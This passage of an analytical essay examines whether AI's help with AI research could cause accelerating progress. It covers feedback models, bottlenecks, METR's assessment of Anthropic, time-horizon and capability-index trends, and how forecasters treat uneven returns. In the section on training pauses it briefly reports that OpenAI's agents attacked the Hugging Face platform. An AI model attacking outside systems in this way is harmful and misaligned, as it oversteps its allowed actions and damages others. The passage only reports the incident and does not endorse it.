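Shorter rounds are more powerful than larger gains. Ord cites a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months, so the total never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow. If no round can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but after that speed doubles every three months. By the end of year five, speed has doubled nine times, to 512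 times the original, and is still growing sixteenfold a year.

Ord thinks a lower limit is very likely. A loop in which an AI rewrites the software around a fixed model can take seconds, but that covers only a small part of what makes AI research better. Improving the main training run takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have phases. Growth would begin as an exponential at the human pace, speed up as rounds got shorter, settle into a faster exponential once rounds could get no shorter, and level off near some limit on capability. These changes of pace could occur even if improvements stayed equally hard to find. An observer of an AI programme with strong feedback could easily mistake them for signs of easy and hard regions in the search space.

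### A toy simulation of a widening search

The equations treat the search space as a smooth slope, so they leave out local optima. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (niplav, 2020) simulates a searcher on a rugged landscape, where each point represents an algorithm and its height represents how good that algorithm is at searching. How far the searcher can reach depends on its own height.

At each step the searcher's resources grow by 0.1 per cent, and it moves to the best adjacent point if that is an improvement. It then examines a box around its position and moves to the highest point inside. The size of the box depends on the searcher's score multiplied by its resources. When the searcher is stuck on a local peak, the box therefore grows slightly with its resources until it contains a higher peak. Moving to that peak raises the searcher's score, which widens the box again.

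niplav generated 14 landscapes with between one and eight dimensions and ran the searcher once on each, for 2,048 steps. In nine of the runs its score jumped after the first step, once in four runs, twice in another four and three times in one. A single jump in one run made the searcher about 16 times as capable. In another run the score reached 246 on the fourth step and stopped there, leaving only the slow growth in resources.

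The five landscapes without later jumps all had fewer than 300,000 points, and the nine with later jumps all had more than a million. niplav suggests that jumps come later and are larger in bigger spaces. Another possible explanation is that the searcher ran out of room in the small landscapes. With a score of 246 in a cube 65 points wide, it could see 39 points in every direction, which is most of the cube.

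niplav is frank about the limits. The landscapes came from a method for drawing artificial mountains, which gives neighbouring points similar heights and almost never gives a point the value zero, whereas most real algorithms would be useless as searchers. One run per landscape is also very few. There was no comparison with a searcher whose reach stayed the same, so the results don't show how much the feedback contributed. The simulation demonstrates that feedback can turn a fixed landscape into long standstills and sudden jumps, but gives no reason to expect a particular number or size of jumps in AI.

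### Why a growth spurt can end

An AI that speeds up research will probably help with some parts of it more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can cause a growth spurt, a temporary acceleration that ends when the component being improved stops limiting the whole. In their example, training needs two processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by

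1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both start at 1 and AI can improve only the second.

| A₂ | Overall efficiency | Effect of a further 1 per cent gain in A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 per cent |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 per cent |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 per cent |

The first tenfold gain raises overall efficiency by 82 per cent, and the second raises it by only 9 per cent. A hundredfold improvement in one process therefore less than doubles overall efficiency. Progress would seem to have entered a hard region, even if AI were improving the second process as fast as before.

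The remedy is to improve the first process. At the start, a 1 per cent gain there produced a 0.5 per cent gain overall, and it now produces 0.99 per cent. If AI learns to help with that process too, the spurt can resume.

A spurt can also end when little room for improvement is left. If the low-level code that runs a model uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, perfect code would only double the model's speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. AI may therefore help least with the search for new architectures, even though one of them, the transformer, brought the largest known gain in training efficiency.

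The same unevenness could affect what the models can do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones keep improving at their old pace, perhaps because the broad ones need data that nobody has collected.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

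Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has reached self-sustaining acceleration, in which growth speeds up even when outside inputs such as human labour and training compute are held fixed. Their test uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it, and acceleration is self-sustaining if that product exceeds 1.

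They multiply three quantities:

- The return to research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they put this at 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests.
- The response of research effort to capability, which nobody has measured directly.

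The product exceeds 1 if the unknown quantity is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using the 16 points gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies at the start of that period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, later estimated that it made them about four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point would have raised productivity by about 9 per cent. That gain is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

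A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9 per cent per point, the loop's strength is about 0.56, so an outside improvement worth 1 unit eventually brings another 0.56, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 units. An AI programme could more than double its pace this way, but it would still need more people and chips to keep going.

The average may also hide a rising trend. If the gain per point had climbed steadily from almost nothing to 17 per cent over those 16 points, the total would still be about fourfold, but the last two points would have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the returns are probably increasing.

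The threshold is uncertain. One estimate is that efficiency in training leading models grows 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent if effort still triples. Another estimate, which covers all stages of development, is tenfold growth. That would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent already observed. The calculation therefore helps identify what to measure, but it gives only weak evidence that AI is below the threshold.

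Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses similar evidence but considers a future in which AI can do all the research, so that more efficient software directly supplies more researchers. In that case, progress accelerates if software improves faster than the research effort behind it has grown, and the report finds that software probably does improve faster. In Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, the two growth rates are equal. The disagreement is largely about a later stage of automation, and a small change in either growth rate would decide whether progress accelerates at that stage.

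### What laboratories report

Laboratories' own figures suggest that AI's share of the work is growing quickly. In July 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic reported that its engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a test of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model made a better choice than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

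By September, Anthropic was saying that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). None of these figures measures the speed of progress. A laboratory can use a hundred times as much AI because AI has become cheaper or more convenient, and more code doesn't necessarily produce better models. The 26 per cent figure also gives little indication of whether the work Claude leads was delaying the rest.

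METR came closer to measuring speed in a review of Anthropic that it published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's index of tests, the pace of progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times that of the previous 19 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It found that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share.

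This is the best evidence so far that feedback has changed the pace of AI progress, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. The index also favours tasks that are easy to verify, where AI may be improving unusually fast. And progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration could come from Anthropic leaving a hard region of the search space.

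The overall speed-up is also much smaller than some employees reported in informal polls, where they said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, it contributes a factor of about 1.7. A twelvefold speed-up on 46 per cent of the work, with no help on the rest, would produce the same overall speed-up. The employees may have overestimated, but large gains on some tasks are compatible with a modest gain overall.

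In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop below the threshold can produce a pace 1.9 times as fast, so this speed-up doesn't show that acceleration has become self-sustaining. Anthropic's researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon become more important. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the findings and said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

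### Getting through a hard region

Feedback helps a search through a hard region only if the searcher's earlier gains still make it better at searching there. *Why AI may not foom* analyzes this by sorting possible improvements into tiers, easiest first, each of which doubles the quality of the AI's software. If doubling the quality also doubles research speed, and each tier contains twice as much work as the one before, every tier takes the same time.

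| Work in each tier, in years at the starting speed | Years each tier takes |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 2, 40, 8, 16 | 1, 1, 10, 1, 1 |
| 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | 1, 1.5, 2.3, 3.4, 5.1 |
| 1, 1.5, 2.3, 3.4, 5.1 | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42, 0.32 |

In the second row, one tier is ten times as hard as it would be if it followed the pattern. This adds nine years to the search, which then returns to its old pace. The improving searcher finishes all five tiers in 14 years, while one that never improved would need 67. In the third row, no single tier is unusually hard, but the work grows faster than the searcher's ability, so progress keeps slowing. A permanent change in how quickly difficulty rises therefore matters more in the long run than one very hard step.

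A complete standstill in results need not last long either. *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a scenario in which chips stop improving for ten years and then start again after a breakthrough. If the researchers are software already running at 64 times human speed, they can do ten years of human work in about eight weeks. Their speed doesn't increase during the standstill, but the earlier gains still shorten it.

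Self-improvement works when more thinking eventually leads to a breakthrough. A compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions, can process its own code and make itself faster once. Running it again gains nothing, because the faster version applies the same optimizations as the old one. Yudkowsky remarked that such a system could remain stuck "for a billion years". An AI at a local optimum is stuck in the same way unless its gains have also given it new kinds of move, such as longer jumps or a better description of the problem.

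A search can also slow down because a more capable AI can't speed up all of the work. Suppose that 10 of the 40 years of work in the hard tier are training runs and experiments that take the same time however capable the AI is. At four times the starting speed, the tier takes 17.5 years, instead of the 10 it would take if all the work sped up. At 64 times the starting speed, it still takes about 10.5 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for those runs and experiments.

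Forethought's 2025 report treats slow training and limited computing power for experiments as the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. It argues that better algorithms have made both training and experiments more efficient in the past and could keep doing so. These gains would help with a region that is hard because it needs many experiments. They would help less if the benefit of the next improvement only appears in very large models, as with the Chinchilla rule, because every test would then need a lot of computing power.

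For now, feedback seems most likely to help AI research get through hard regions where a computer can quickly score each attempt, because AI systems can already search there largely on their own. When progress depends on choosing the right question or on a training run that lasts months, they mostly assist people, who still determine how fast the work goes.

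## What uneven returns mean for forecasting AI

Suppose a quantity doubles every four months. It grows 8-fold in the first year and would grow 64-fold over two years at the same rate. But after the first year, the search enters a new region and the doubling time may change. Growth over the two years could therefore vary widely, and we can't predict it from the first year's figures.

| Doubling time after the first year | Growth over two years | Time to reach 64-fold growth |
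|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16-fold | 4 years |
| 4 months (no change) | 64-fold | 2 years |
| 2 months | 512-fold | 1.5 years |

A forecaster might give the slow case a 25 per cent chance, the fast case 25 per cent and no change 50 per cent. The median forecast is still 64-fold growth in two years. But average growth over two years rises to 164-fold because the fast case is so large, and the average time to reach 64-fold growth lengthens to 2.4 years because the slow case takes so long. The same beliefs therefore seem to favour speed if you average how far AI will get by a given date, but delay if you average how long it will take to reach a given level. So roughness alone doesn't favour early or late dates, and a forecaster would need evidence about which kind of region comes next to move the median.

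The forecast widens more when easy and hard regions last longer, because short ones partly cancel out. Suppose each year has one of these three doubling times, with the same odds. If each year is independent of the last, the standard deviation after four years is 3.6 doublings, or a factor of 12. If the first year's doubling time lasts for all four years, the standard deviation is 7.1 doublings, or a factor of about 140.

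### METR's time horizon

The best-known AI trend of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model's chance of success is one half. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

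The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 5 hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 5 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 188 days | 3.8-fold | 2.6 years |
| 2023 | 129 days | 7.1-fold | 1.8 years |
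| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

The doubling times for 2019 and 2023 come from METR's results file, as reported by the writer Dror Poleg. The 2024 figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Later accounts mostly put the recent doubling time at about four months. The choice of starting point changes the forecast by more than a year. A late one is right if the search has entered a lasting easy region, and an early one is better if the recent pace is temporary.

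METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the set contains few very long tasks and that the human times for those are often guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every four months, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress, so the trend could bend sharply and researchers might not be sure of it for a year.

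The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because an error that stretches every task time by the same factor raises the whole line without changing its slope. But if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too.

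The way time horizons are measured also affects the shape of the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models went from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the measure may explain part of the acceleration in those years. It can't easily explain the rise from about one hour to about five between February and November 2025, a doubling roughly every four months, because difficulty increases more evenly with task length in that range.

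*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations. These evaluations added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

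### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so harder tests can still measure progress when models approach full marks on older ones. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, in data up to December 2025. That was about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. The faster pace has roughly held. Epoch's later estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

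In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, 8 points a year is a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year is a doubling every four months. The two series therefore show a similar acceleration. They are not independent evidence, though, because they cover many of the same models and some of the same kinds of task.

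The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models. Laboratories train these partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result. The dates fit only loosely, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after Epoch's estimated change of pace. But the data are noisy, so the exact date of the change is uncertain.

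### A new region or more pressure

More computing power alone is unlikely to explain the extra seven points a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points to the index, so seven extra points would require an extra factor of about 2.9 every year. They cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which means its growth would have had to jump to about 12- to 15-fold a year. Nobody has reported anything like that, although Cunningham and colleagues note that data on training compute since 2024 is scarce. Total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, with no sign of a sudden jump in 2024.

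The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers, and laboratories have deliberately shifted their efforts toward them. Progress did not accelerate in the same way on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that recent training has not focused on. Epoch cautions that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little data to detect a change reliably.

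If laboratories had only moved effort from one kind of task to another, we would expect progress on the neglected tasks to slow down. Instead, it only failed to speed up, which is weaker evidence of a shift in effort. This doesn't rule out either a shift in effort or a new source of easy gains. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning opened an easy region for checkable tasks and laboratories then moved effort into it. Forecasts for checkable tasks should therefore allow for a return to the earlier 8 points a year once the method's best gains are gone, and forecasts for work that depends on judgement shouldn't assume that the faster pace ever applied.

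### Four reasons a trend can bend

A bend in a trend has at least four possible causes, and they lead to different forecasts.

| Cause | What has changed | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Improvements are easier or harder to find | The gain per unit of effort changes |
| Pressure | Laboratories apply more or less effort | The old pace returns when the old effort does |
| Bottleneck | One input limits the rest | More of that input restores progress, and more of the others does little |
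| Measuring instrument | The test no longer tracks ability evenly | Other tests of the same ability show no bend |

When gains shrink, the test itself is usually the easiest cause to check. On many tests, scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. A model that improves by equal steps might score 50, 73, 88, 95 and then 98 per cent. Its gains shrink from 23 points to 3, as they would in a hard region of the search space, even though its ability is still rising at the same rate.

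The way a test is scored can also create a leap. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller language models and appeared in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these leaps came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten steps and counts only if all ten are right. As accuracy on each step rises from 50 to 70, 90 and 98 per cent, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1 to 3, 35 and 82 per cent. Scoring each step separately makes the leap disappear. However, if only a fully correct answer is useful, the leap is real for the people using the model. Forecasters therefore need to track accuracy on each step to anticipate the change, and the share of fully correct answers to judge when it will affect users.

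Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, takes this objection further by arguing that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. An apparent acceleration in AI may therefore result only from the choice of scale. This is a good reason to distrust a bend in a trend that appears on only one scale. It matters less for forecasts of events, such as the first time METR's staff find an AI-designed evaluation useful, because the date of an event doesn't depend on the scale.

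The training pauses of 2026 are an example of changing pressure. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. At 15 points a year on the Epoch index, two weeks of lost progress is about 0.6 points, less than the one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A six-month pause would reduce progress by more than 7 points, and anyone who didn't know about it could mistake the slowdown for a hard region. Pressure can also shift without a pause. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the working time recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved into that work.

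A bottleneck is harder to distinguish from a change of slope. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further achieves nothing. Researchers would seem to have run out of good ideas. If T then rose to 1,000 and A had already reached 1,000, capability would jump to a million. The ideas were valuable all along, but the compute to use them was missing. Growth spurts need the same kind of test.

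### What bent at Anthropic

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 shows how hard this diagnosis is in practice. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public models alone fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, followed by the old pace. Adding the unreleased models makes a lasting change of pace more convincing. If the index normally rises by 14 points a year and then gains 28 in one year, the forecast gain over three years, including the fast one, is 56 points for a single step and 84 for a lasting change.

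METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, partly by ruling out other explanations. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted.

There are other possible explanations. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. A laboratory that is behind can use methods others have already found, so its search is easier until it catches up. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only 17 per cent above Epoch's estimate for the field, which suggests that not every laboratory accelerated as sharply as Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration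 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the report had several plausible interpretations.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But METR had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review.

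### How forecasters treat unevenness

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, relies heavily on METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." *AI 2027* assumed that the horizon's doublings would get faster. Small changes in doubling time compound quickly. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. If every doubling takes four months, 10 fit, and if each takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, about seven do.

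This approach allows the pace to change, but only in one direction and by a regular amount. A rough space could instead produce several fast doublings, a long delay and then more fast doublings. A forecaster could model this by letting the doubling time change at unpredictable moments, though there is little data for estimating how often it changes.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050 if it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition that covers nearly all non-physical occupations. The median date gives little information about how uneven experts expect progress to be, because someone who expects slow progress throughout can give the same year as someone who expects a fast phase followed by a long obstacle.

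Asking about the pace itself is more informative. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. METR later estimated a speed-up of 1.9 in about a year at Anthropic. That estimate uses a different measure and covers only one company, but it makes those probabilities look low.

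For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether there was a clear, continuous path to AI that automates AI research. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics were more divided and several expected major obstacles. One professor who saw no obstacle pictured the work as an enormous search through the settings of models and their training, which enough computing power could automate. Sceptics thought AI would need fundamental breakthroughs to escape local optima.

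The two groups in effect described different search spaces, one a long slope and the other rugged. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, in which case an automated search would have no score to guide it.

Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress first-hand, so their view deserves some weight. But AI companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and academics have professional reasons to sound sceptical. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample was not random, so the interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for how many took each side.

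### The case for simple extrapolation

A forecaster could reasonably ignore all this and extend the trend. METR compared several curves using models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also saw no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would eventually require. Each year in that period, people had reasons to expect an obstacle, but the trend continued.

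Simple methods have also made some good predictions. In April 2026, before METR had tested Claude Mythos Preview, Donahue (2026) predicted in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone* that the model would have a time horizon of about 16 hours. Donahue based this on the relation between general test scores and time horizons in earlier models. METR later estimated the horizon at 16 hours or more. This supports the prediction, although if the true horizon was longer, METR's tasks could not have shown by how much.

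Recent extrapolations that failed were often too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts much too conservative. If the horizon doubled every four months, 12 hours in February would become more than 70 by December.

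Forecasts missed by more on tasks that models must complete without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted that the time horizon for these tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon in 2026 at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. People are more likely to write about surprising misses than about forecasts that came true, so these cases exaggerate how often extrapolation fails. Still, they are a reason not to assume that an unexpected region will be a hard one.

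The strongest objection is that the line may describe performance on tests rather than real work. Naam calculates that AI can complete real research tasks with 80 per cent success only if they would take a person about 9 minutes or less at Google, or 16 at OpenAI. He finds that horizons extrapolated from test scores are 33 to 41 times as long, and that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If real work follows the same trend at all, a factor of 33 means it lags by about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace.

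OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do with a 23 per cent success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Researchers choose which work to give the agents, and the mix may have changed. Even so, the results suggest that agents are improving quickly at real research work, while high reliability lags behind.

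Simple extrapolation is therefore a good starting point for forecasting progress on checkable tasks over the next year or so. It is a weaker guide for longer forecasts, because a move to a different region of the search space becomes more likely, and for work that is harder to check.

### Early signs of a change in slope

When a laboratory reaches a hard region of the search space, it can maintain its pace of progress by spending more, so the first sign of difficulty may be higher spending. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish how much compute they use for experiments, by area and over time. They cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10 per cent. In a hypothetical case, efficiency triples every year while experimental compute grows 3.3-fold, roughly as fast as the world's stock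 of AI chips.

| Year | Experimental compute | Gain in efficiency | Doublings per 100 units of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3-fold | 1.58 |
| 2 | 330 | 3-fold | 0.48 |
| 3, if the usual pattern continues | 1,090 | 3-fold | 0.15 |
| 3, in a hard region | 3,300 | 3-fold | 0.05 |

The efficiency trend is the same in both versions of year 3, but the hard region takes three times as much compute. Gains per unit of compute fall every year in this example, so the warning sign of a hard region is that they suddenly fall faster than usual. If they fell more slowly or began to rise, that would be an early sign of an easy region.

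This figure can mislead if researchers switch to larger experiments or if something other than compute limits their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling compute would help a lot but doubling researchers would hardly help, the problem is a shortage of compute. If doubling both would help much less than it would have a year earlier, the search has probably entered a harder region.

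Differences between kinds of work could also give early warning. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs, 35 per cent of attempts to launch them, and 25 per cent of attempts to write the code that runs finished models. A rapid rise in the lowest success rates would suggest that a bottleneck was easing. Faster progress on tasks that depend on judgement, such as choosing experiments or designing evaluations, would be stronger evidence of a new region of the search space, because laboratories can't produce it just by training models more on problems with checkable answers.

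Forecasters should also date each model by when its training finished, where that is known. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of the unreleased models METR examined completed training between July and October 2026. Forecasters who wait for public releases will see a change in the pace of progress months late. They may also mistake a delayed release for a slowdown, or several releases close together for a sudden advance.
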